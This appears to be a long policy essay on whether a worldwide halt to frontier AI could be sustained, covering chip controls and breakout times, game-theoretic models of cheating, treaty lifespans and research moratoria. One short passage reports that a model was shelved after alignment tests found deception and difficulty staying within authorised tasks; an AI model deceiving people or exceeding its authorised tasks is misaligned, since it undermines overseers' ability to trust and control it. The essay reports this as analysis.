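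Stopping sales lengthens breakout time only for those who don't already have enough chips, and the number already sold is growing fast. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly less than Nvidia's production in 2026 alone. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a country's stock grew from 100,000 to 900,000 H100s before sales stopped, its computing time in the example above would fall from ten months to one.

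Most AI chips are in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. China has received about 10%, including chips it makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner and leaves out smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The United States, which now controls the supply chain, is therefore also the country best placed to break out of a worldwide halt. Five American companies own about 71% of the chip stock, so inspectors should be able to find most of it easily.

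Chips wear out, and if a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made replacements, the stock would halve in about seven years. An agreement that stopped production as well as sales would therefore slowly lengthen breakout times, but they would stay short for a long time first.

Developers might also train one model across many sites. They would still need the chips, so this wouldn't get round a limit on supply, but the chips would be harder to find because inspectors look for large buildings that draw a lot of power. The main obstacle is slow connections between sites. Even within a single data centre, each chip in Nvidia's current systems can exchange data nine times faster with chips in its own rack than with chips in other racks. Better training methods could make slow connections less of a problem, and the research ban that Scher and colleagues drafted would cover those methods.

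### Can control be renewed?

Control of chips can last if the companies that hold it keep improving their technology. TSMC plans two more generations of its manufacturing process by 2029. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 next year. A country cut off from each new generation falls further behind. But new chips don't reduce what old chips can do, so this lead can't keep anyone below a fixed level of capability.

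Better tracking could help. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and location verification, which would let a seller or regulator check where a chip is. Bills in the Senate would have the government track AI chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But a check built into new chips wouldn't cover chips made earlier, so each year of delay leaves more chips that inspectors must find some other way.

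Joint control by the United States and China would make the biggest difference. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, both governments would track new chips as factories made them and find existing ones through sales records, power use, inspections and intelligence. The controls would then cover Chinese factories, which could otherwise be used to get around them. A country outside the agreement would have to replace both countries' supply chains.

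Neither government is close to this. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At their next meeting, in November, they left their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Do controls speed up substitution?

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to use Chinese chips. AI developers that can't buy enough chips from Nvidia run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips and find faults in the software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could become a cycle that improves the chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it has barely begun. Supporters of selling American chips to China conclude that the sales would take customers from Huawei and slow it down.

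IFP, another Washington think tank, replies that Huawei is short of chips rather than customers. Controls on equipment limit how many chips it can make, and Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips whatever American companies sell. China's ban on the H20 supports this reply, because Beijing turned away American chips to promote its own.

The controls on equipment and memory therefore probably slow China more than the controls on finished chips speed it up, at least while production is the limit. That could change in the 2030s if China has built an independent supply chain by then, partly in response to the controls. Foreign governments would no longer be able to cut it off.

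### How many years?

These ranges, counted from December 2026, are judgements about how long each point will prevent China from making AI chips at roughly Nvidia's 2026 scale.

| Narrow point | Likely to hold for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | 5–15 years | China's own machines are unlikely before 2030 and must then work reliably in large numbers |
| Leading factories | 4–10 years | Stacked logic and larger packages could partly make up for older machines |
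| HBM | 2–5 years | Chinese production is starting from very little but growing fast |
| Chip design | 0–3 years | Chinese designs exist, and mainly the software is behind |

The upper figures hold only if the United States and its allies keep the controls in place. Judging by their record so far, individual American rules might last a few months to a few years, so a political decision could easily end control before Chinese engineers catch up.

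Joint control could last longer against everyone else. China has faced some of these controls since 2019 and, despite its size, still makes less than a twentieth of Nvidia's output. A smaller country starting now would probably need well over ten years to build a full supply chain. But better algorithms might make a full supply chain unnecessary long before then.

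## Does the temptation to abandon restraint grow with time?

A government can choose to end chip controls, and people can abandon any other safeguard they maintain deliberately. The temptation to do so may grow each year, depending on how dangerous each side believes the forbidden AI to be and how the gain from breaking restraint compares with the losses that follow. Economists have long studied that comparison by asking why firms that fix prices don't cheat on one another.

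### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries agree to hold back AI, and each year each country either keeps the agreement or cheats. If both keep it, each gets a reward *R*. If only one cheats, it gets *T*, the temptation, and the other gets *S*. If both cheat, each gets *P*. When *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

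Repetition can change this, because a country that cheats today may lose cooperation later. Let δ be the weight that a country places on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Suppose also that once either side cheats, neither ever cooperates again. Keeping to the agreement is then worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* every year after that, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts only if keeping to the agreement is worth at least as much, which means that

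δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the bar is 0.50 when the temptation is 5, 0.75 when it is 9, and 0.90 when it is 21.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance of being around next year. A leader who cares only about results while in office, and has a one in four chance of leaving each year, can't have a δ above 0.75. That leader would cheat if the temptation reached 21.

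Restraint is even harder to sustain when both sides can see the temptation growing. Suppose both know that the temptation will become irresistible in 2035. Neither then has any future cooperation to lose in 2034, so both cheat that year. The same reasoning applies to 2033 and every earlier year, so both cheat now. Uncertainty about the date prevents this. A 10% chance each year that the temptation becomes irresistible multiplies the discount factor δ by 0.9.

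People in laboratory experiments follow this theory only roughly. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers covering 2,415 people. Players cooperated less when cheating paid more, as the formula implies. They also cooperated less when being cheated cost them more, although *S* doesn't appear in the formula. Many cheated even when δ was high enough for cooperation to last.

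Practice made players respond much more to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing that chance from about 10% to 90% raises first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth. Governments have some practice with arms control but can't rehearse the arrival of superintelligence, so the estimate for first-time players is probably the better guide.

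### Price wars in good times

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, explain why a high immediate gain makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose *N* firms keep prices high and each earns a profit π. A firm that undercuts the others slightly can take the whole market and earn about *N*π, a gain of (*N* − 1)π. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and the cheat loses future profits worth *K*. Cheating pays if

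(*N* − 1)π > *K*.

A boom raises π, so the temptation grows, but the punishment *K* stays the same because in this model today's demand doesn't affect tomorrow's.

Suppose three firms each earn 10 in a normal year and 20 in a boom, and *K* is 30. Cheating gains a firm 20 in a normal year, which isn't worth the punishment, but 40 in a boom, which is. The firms can still collude during the boom, though less fully, by lowering prices until each earns 15, so that cheating gains no more than 30.

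An AI agreement has less of this flexibility. Governments could loosen its limits on safe uses when the pressure rises, but loosening its limits on dangerous AI would mean the safeguard had failed.

The evidence from industry is mixed. In a 1984 version of the paper, Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that happened when demand was high, among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but some support for the model's prediction about profit margins.

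The model also depends on the boom being temporary, as *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) shows by extending it to lasting changes in growth. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, firms can see a recession coming. They gain most from cheating in a boom, but they find it hardest to collude in a recession because they then have less future profit to lose.

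AI's growth looks more like a lasting rise than a temporary boom. If that rise quadrupled every payoff in the repeated game, from 5, 3 and 1 to 20, 12 and 4, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation would stay at 0.50. The temptation to abandon restraint grows only if the gain from cheating rises faster than the value of continued cooperation.

### What is growing in AI

The money at stake has grown very fast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the results it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of that, so other organisations were spending about $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products. Organisations that had spent this much would press hard against a halt.

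However, these figures overstate the income companies would lose in a halt. They could still sell access to existing models, so they would lose only the extra income from better ones. The pressure might also ease after a few years, once investors had moved their money elsewhere.

The temptation also rises as the forbidden step gets closer, even if the prize stays the same. To a country with a δ of 0.9, a prize ten years away is worth 35% of its full value today, and a prize one year away is worth 90%.

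Falling costs have less effect on the gain from cheating. If superintelligence were worth a trillion dollars to whoever built it, cutting the cost from $10 billion to $1 billion would raise the net gain by less than 1%. But many more groups could then afford to cheat.

Military advantage probably raises the temptation most, because it works through fear as well as ambition. A country close to superintelligence has more to gain by cheating and more to lose if an equally close rival cheats first. Medical benefits also add pressure, since each cure found with the help of permitted AI would make forbidden AI look more promising.

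But the danger may become clearer over the same years. Carlsmith expects political will to change as evidence of the threats builds up and AI affects people's lives more directly. If leaders come to believe that building superintelligence would probably kill them, they may not be tempted to build it even if the potential gains have grown.

### If the danger is great enough

For this reason, Carlsmith doubts that the AI race has to be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, if a country builds superintelligence first, the risk of human extinction is 50%, and if humanity survives, that country leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and the rival leads if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the outcome is somewhere between what the two countries prefer.

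If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Each country may therefore prefer to hold back as long as the other does, even if nobody enforces an agreement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may leave to chase a hare if they doubt one another.

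A simple example shows how much depends on beliefs. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

| Believed extinction risk if the country builds first / its rival does / neither rushes | Both hold back | Country rushes alone | Both rush | Rival rushes alone |
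|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 60% / 10% | 67.5 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 20% / 30% / 10% | 67.5 | 80 | 57.5 | 35 |
| No risk | 75 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

With Carlsmith's risks, the game is a stag hunt. If the country thinks its own risk from rushing is only 20%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing gives it a better outcome whatever the rival does. The game changes at a risk of 32.5%. A country that sees no danger gains nothing from mutual restraint and would refuse it if waiting had any downside. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a country makes the situation worse than either game, since it will rush regardless and won't want a deal.

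Hatred of the rival can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but only if it is extreme. With Carlsmith's risks, and a shared world valued halfway between one the country leads and one its rival leads, rushing alone is better than mutual restraint only if the country values the rival-led world at less than about 11% of the one it leads.

Doubt about the danger is a more likely cause. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's figures are right and a 50% chance that the danger is imaginary. The average risk of extinction is then 25% from rushing alone and 5% from holding back together. Rushing alone is worth 75 and holding back together about 71, so the leader rushes.

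Safety research could have the same effect. If work during a pause cut the risk of rushing alone from 50% to 30%, while the risk of waiting stayed at 10%, rushing would be worth 70 and holding back 67.5. A pause might therefore be most fragile when researchers have solved part of the problem and one side thinks that is enough.

Even in a stag hunt, each country needs some trust in the other. With the values above, holding back is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that assuming the rival will cheat can be self-fulfilling.

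An agreement can fail even if the temptation to abandon it never grows, because new leaders can bring new beliefs. Suppose each of two countries has a 20% chance of changing its leader in any year, and one new leader in four thinks the danger is imaginary. The chance that at least one country gets such a leader is then almost 10% each year and more than 50% over seven years.

*The Coalition* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) compares an AI halt to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Such alliances last only as long as the threat does. The essay's seven examples lasted between two and ten years, with a median of four, but MIRI's team thinks a halt might have to last decades. Unlike those alliances, a successful halt would keep people from seeing the threat, so they may start to doubt that it exists.

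### What AI companies have done

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, after 29 months.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its own evidence was weak. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing the think tank RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

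Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, puts more weight on competition. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

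The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so.

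A player in a stag hunt would make commitments like these, because it holds back when the others do. But a company would race against racing rivals in either game, so we can't tell from the dropped pledge which one Anthropic is in. A better test is whether Anthropic would hold back if its competitors did. It has committed to doing so in writing, but a single careless competitor would release it from its commitment to match the others.

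Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge also does not prove that the temptation had grown. Anthropic writes that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge in advance because it expected that pausing alone would be useless or worse. Countries in the repeated game also abandon restraint in advance when they expect cooperation to collapse.

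People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. An Anthropic insider writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such promises worthless. That loss of trust matters in a stag hunt, where each side's restraint depends on whether it expects restraint from the others.

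OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay by itself. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and kept developing new models in the meantime. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that deceives them. The decision is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if a model were safe enough to sell but too dangerous for the world, and pausing would delay the company by years.

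### Making restraint worth keeping

The bar for cooperation is lower when keeping to the agreement is worth more, cheating gains less, the aftermath of cheating is worse, or the other side responds sooner. The table shows how large each change would have to be on its own. It starts from the hardest case above, where *T* = 21, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a response takes a year and the bar is 0.90.

| Remedy | Start | To lower the bar to 0.75 | To lower it to 0.50 |
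|---|---|---|---|
| Make cooperation pay more (*R*) | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Make cheating gain less (*T*) | 21 | 9 | 5 |
| Make the aftermath worse (*P*) | 1 | −3 | −15 |
| Respond faster | 12 months | 4.4 months | 1.8 months |

Sharing benefits works well in this example, since raising the reward by 8 does as much as worsening the aftermath by 16, but it is hard to make the offer believable. Carlsmith quotes two such plans. In Dario Amodei's, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and then offers AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's, the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that America will win. Both plans begin with a race, so they can't sustain a halt that is already in place. A country that had won might also decide that it no longer needed to share. An offer of present benefits, such as access to medical AI, is easier to trust,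 because each country can check every year that it is receiving them and would lose them if it cheated.

Allowing safe uses of AI increases the benefits of cooperating and reduces the gains from cheating, because people can get some of the cures and income without the forbidden AI. Carlsmith thinks people would have to give up more of these benefits than Aguirre hopes. But the permitted industry would keep chips and skilled staff in place, so a country would need less time to break out.

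Faster detection helps in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma it shortens the time a cheat can profit, and in the stag hunt it gives each side a reason to trust the other. Detection works much better for data centres than for research on algorithms. Carlsmith fears that even countries convinced of the danger might continue such research in secret, because each would expect the others to do the same.

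Inspectors can also raise false alarms. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) describes an earlier model in which firms can't see how much their rivals produce. When the price falls, they can't tell whether somebody has cheated or demand has dropped, so price wars break out even when nobody has cheated. In an AI agreement, a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm that ended cooperation would reduce a δ of 0.94 to 0.89, just below the bar of 0.90.

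Shorter punishments would limit the damage from false alarms, but they deter less. In the lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where *T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *P* = 1, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.50 if punishment lasts forever, 0.54 if it lasts three rounds and 0.62 if it lasts two. Deterring a large temptation takes a much longer punishment. When *T* = 21, a country that cheats gains 18 at once and loses 2 in each year of punishment, so even a perfectly patient country would cheat unless the punishment lasted at least nine years. Judging by how quickly the United States has relaxed its chip rules, few governments would expect sanctions to last that long.

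Force is the harsher alternative. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres in places that other countries could attack if the agreement broke down. That would make cheating riskier, but an attack could start a war between great powers.

All these penalties work only if somebody can still impose them on the cheat. If cheating quickly produces a superintelligence that its builder controls, the others may be powerless to respond. If nobody controls it, there may be no one left to punish. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating and governments have to act on it within the breakout time.

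The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects superintelligence to attract so many powerful people, regardless of the risk, that threats won't deter them all. It concludes that a coalition would have to make unsafe development impossible, not just unattractive. Nobody can make it completely impossible, but a longer breakout time would give other countries more chance to stop a leader who didn't believe in the danger.

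## How long have arms-control treaties and technology bans lasted?

Governments have been making agreements to limit dangerous weapons for more than a century. These are ten of the best known, with how long each lasted, counting up to December 2026.

| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended, or its present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (warships of five naval powers) | August 1923 to December 1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave |
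| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (American and Soviet missile defences) | October 1972 to June 2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew so that it could build missile defences |
| INF Treaty (American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range) | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, citing a Russian missile that broke the treaty |
| New START (American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 | It expired without a successor |
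| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to October 2025 | 10 | The United States left in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (spread of nuclear weapons) | Since March 1970 | 57 | In force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since March 1975 | 52 | In force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
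| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy the ozone layer) | Since January 1989 | 38 | In force, despite some illegal production in China in the 2010s |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since April 1997 | 30 | In force, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Mine Ban Treaty (anti-personnel landmines) | Since March 1999 | 28 | In force, but five European countries left between December 2025 and February 2026 |

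New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which they used in 2021. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow offered to keep the main limits, while Washington said it wanted a better deal that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026).

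China has little reason to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the three presidents agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals.

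Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which never joined and so has always been free to use mines. The NPT has kept nearly all its members, but they struggle to agree on anything new. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes.

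### Why the living and the dead can't simply be averaged

The five agreements that have ended lasted about 20 years on average, and the five that are still going have already lasted about 41. The 20-year average underestimates how long such agreements last because it leaves out the ones that have not ended.

Averaging all ten gives about 30 years, which is also too low because those still in force will last longer than they have so far. Their durations are right-censored, meaning we know only the minimum.

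A better method is to divide the number of endings by the total number of years in which an ending could have happened. Five endings in 303 treaty-years gives a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year. If that rate stayed constant, half of all such agreements would end within about 42 years. With only five endings, the 95% range for the 42-year figure is about 18 to 130 years.

Even this estimate mixes two kinds of agreement. The five that ended each restrained a few named countries, most of them rivals, while the five still in force are open to nearly every country. For the agreements between a few countries, five endings in 99 years is a rate of 5% a year. At that rate, half would end within about 14 years.

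An AI halt led by the United States and China would depend on two rivals, so the higher rate is probably the better guide. The halt would also need most other countries to join. The list is skewed toward the agreements that mattered most or failed most publicly, because people remember those.

### Legal life and effective life

A treaty can remain in force for years while a member violates it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly ran a large weapons programme that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The convention had been in force for 17 years when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed all along (Rodgers and Williams, 2023, *The Irreversibility Paradox*).

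The convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on their defensive research and on outbreaks of disease, but only 35 countries did so in 2003. In 2022, the best year up to then, 98 of the 185 members reported. Rodgers and Williams think the United States kept to the convention despite Soviet cheating because it had little interest in building biological weapons itself.

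Other agreements also stopped working before they legally ended. As early as 2008, Russia began testing missiles that the United States considered illegal under the INF Treaty, which ended eleven years later. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, though at first both countries continued to respect the main limits. The Iran deal kept all its members for only 28 months. The five agreements lasted about 15 years on average, instead of 20, if we count the Washington treaty until Japan gave notice and each of the other four until its first break or its legal end, whichever came first.

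A safeguard against AI catastrophe would have to meet a higher standard than most of these treaties. Since the NPT was negotiated, the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. That is a good result for a treaty meant to limit how many countries have the bomb, but an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would fail the first time someone built one. By that standard, the NPT lasted four years, from when it took effect in 1970 until India, which had never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

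The number of countries that could cheat therefore matters a great deal. Suppose ten countries could run a serious secret AI project, and each has an independent 1% chance of starting one in any year. The chance that at least one starts is almost 10% a year. Within seven years, more likely than not, at least one country will have started, though the agreement might still be legally in force.

### What thousands of American agreements show

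Lists of famous treaties are short, so it helps to look at ordinary agreements too. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, studied 7,966 binding international agreements that the United States signed and brought into force between 1982 and 2012. Of these, 5% were treaties, which need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which need a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or only the president's authority if the subject falls within it.

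The State Department publishes a yearly list of agreements in force, and a companion guide records which ones are no longer on it. Nyarko used these to find when each agreement ended, then applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It counts an agreement still in force as having lasted at least as long as it has so far, without guessing when it will end.

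A fifth of the agreements ended during the study. Those had lasted 7.3 years on average, which is again a poor guide to how long agreements last. Dividing the roughly 1,600 endings by about 122,000 agreement-years gives a rate of 1.3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average agreement would last about 76 years, about ten times the average for those that ended during the study.

Treaties were much more durable than executive agreements. A typical agreement made in 1982 had a 15% chance of breaking down by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. If the risk was constant over time, that is about 0.5% a year for treaties and 2.3% for executive agreements. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the party balance in the Senate.

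Nyarko's explanation is that winning two thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, so presidents mostly attempt it for promises they expect the country to keep. Some evidence supports this. When a president had little support in the Senate, treaties ended at about 27% of the rate of executive agreements, compared with 31% when support was stronger. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, and the gap is small.

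If the explanation is right, Senate approval is partly a sign of commitment that already exists, and it wouldn't make a half-hearted AI agreement last decades longer. The Iran deal, which never went to the Senate as a treaty, fits the general pattern. But the Senate had approved both the ABM and INF treaties, and later presidents still withdrew from them.

These rates probably understate the risk that an AI agreement would fail. Most of the agreements in the sample concern matters such as taxes, extradition and routine military cooperation, where neither side gains much by withdrawing. But some of the agreements that ended had expired on schedule, so the rates overstate how often these agreements failed.

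### Do some designs last longer?

European agreements to limit conventional weapons or keep troops out of an area have a better record than their reputation suggests. *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 37 such agreements made since 1918 and classes 18 as successes, four as moderate successes, ten as failures and five as overtaken by events. Twelve are still in effect, including a 1921 convention that keeps military forces off the Åland Islands in the Baltic Sea.

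Many of the successful agreements cover a single island, strait or border zone. Limits on the total forces of great powers did much worse. The Washington treaty, the two London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe are all failures or only moderate successes in Lippert's table. In the formal analysis, agreements were also more likely to fail if they put national limits on great-power rivals, or if such rivals didn't delegate any of the work to an outside body.

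A halt to frontier AI would put national limits on great-power rivals, the least promising combination in this record. Lippert's findings suggest that an independent inspectorate would help. The Washington treaty had none, so each country had to watch the others itself. But delegating work to such a body was only slightly correlated with success, while the involvement of a third country was strongly correlated with it. Third-country involvement may be hard to replicate for AI, because a third country can often police a border between two small states, but no country is in a position to police both the United States and China.

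Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, studied 29 arms-control agreements that had entered into force since 1945 to find the design features shared by those that lasted more than 24 years. In Budlong's model, an agreement needed at least one nuclear-armed member and no provision for transferring technology to last that long. Long life was also associated with having a formal way to settle disputes and, surprisingly, with having no system for verifying that members obeyed.

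Budlong's findings do not justify leaving inspectors out of an AI agreement. Agreements without verification often require less of their members, which makes them easier to keep, and they are less likely to expose cheating that would end them. Budlong measured how long agreements stayed in force and deliberately left out whether members complied, so the Soviet weapons programme did not shorten the recorded life of the Biological Weapons Convention. The result about technology transfer is weaker still, because only two of the agreements provided for it.

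Censoring is a problem here too, because most of the agreements that didn't fit the model were less than 24 years old and could not yet have counted as long-lasting. Budlong also counted an agreement as surviving if another had replaced it. That choice is debatable for a study of design, but it suggests that restraint can outlast any one agreement. American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons began in 1972 and ended in February 2026. No single agreement lasted more than about 15 years, but a series of them covered most of that period, with gaps. The series ended when the two countries let the last agreement expire without agreeing on a replacement.

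### The right to leave

Nearly every arms-control treaty contains the same clause, which lets a country withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used the clause to leave the ABM Treaty, citing the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other countries and groups. North Korea used it to leave the NPT.

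Rodgers and Williams describe a paradox behind these clauses. Each government wants its rival's promise to be hard to reverse, but wants a way out of its own in case the world becomes more dangerous. Legislators often insist on a way out. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to secure one from the INF Treaty because the Soviet Union had more tanks.

Rodgers and Williams studied six agreements and conclude that flexible ones last longer, but their cases only weakly support this. Of the six, they describe only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working fairly well, and the Soviet Union ignored it for 17 years. The INF Treaty, which had the most intrusive inspections and no end date, lasted twice as long as New START, which had looser rules. Almost every treaty has the same exit clause, so the clause can't explain why some last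 longer than others. Their argument that governments would refuse to sign many treaties without an exit clause is stronger.

Drafters can make a treaty harder to leave, but a determined government may ignore the rules. A country that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it has to stay until the war is over. This rule was meant to bind members when they were most tempted to use mines. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

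Notice periods at least give other countries time to react, ranging from three months for the NPT to two years for the Washington treaty. Suppose a country gives three months' notice that it is leaving an AI agreement, obeys the rules until the notice runs out, and then needs a month to train a forbidden model. Its rivals would have four months' warning. If the agreement had removed enough chips to make the training take two years, they would have 27 months. They would also have two years to detect a country that gave no notice.

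Physical measures like these can fail too. In one of the six cases, the United States and Russia each agreed to turn 34 tonnes of plutonium into reactor fuel. The combined amount was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons. The American fuel plant ran so far over budget that President Obama cancelled it in 2016 in favour of diluting and burying the plutonium. Russia objected that buried plutonium could be dug up, and suspended the agreement. Destroying AI chips would be much easier than destroying plutonium, but whoever paid for the chips would have to accept the loss.

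### Bans on research

Scientists and governments have also held back research that wasn't aimed at making weapons. These restraints have been less formal than treaties, and most have been much shorter.

| Restraint | Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt to some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules |
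| Voluntary halt to experiments that make bird flu spread more easily | January 2012 to January 2013 | 1 year | Researchers had planned to stop for 60 days |
| American funding pause on gain-of-function research (work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous) | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years | Case-by-case review replaced it, and the government ordered a new pause on dangerous work in May 2025 |
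| Restraint on creating babies from edited embryos | Since December 2015 | 11 years | The Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke it in 2018, but most scientists still observe it |

The Asilomar halt is the most encouraging precedent for a bridging safeguard. Researchers stopped, worked out how to contain the risk, and resumed under rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The halt lasted only seven months because precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria were already within reach. Few people expect aligning superintelligence to be that quick. The field was also small, and many of the people who called for the halt would have done the experiments themselves.

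The funding pause lasted longer but covered much less. It applied only to work the American government paid for, so it didn't bind private funders or other countries. An American limit on publicly funded AI research would leave out even more, because private companies build the leading models.

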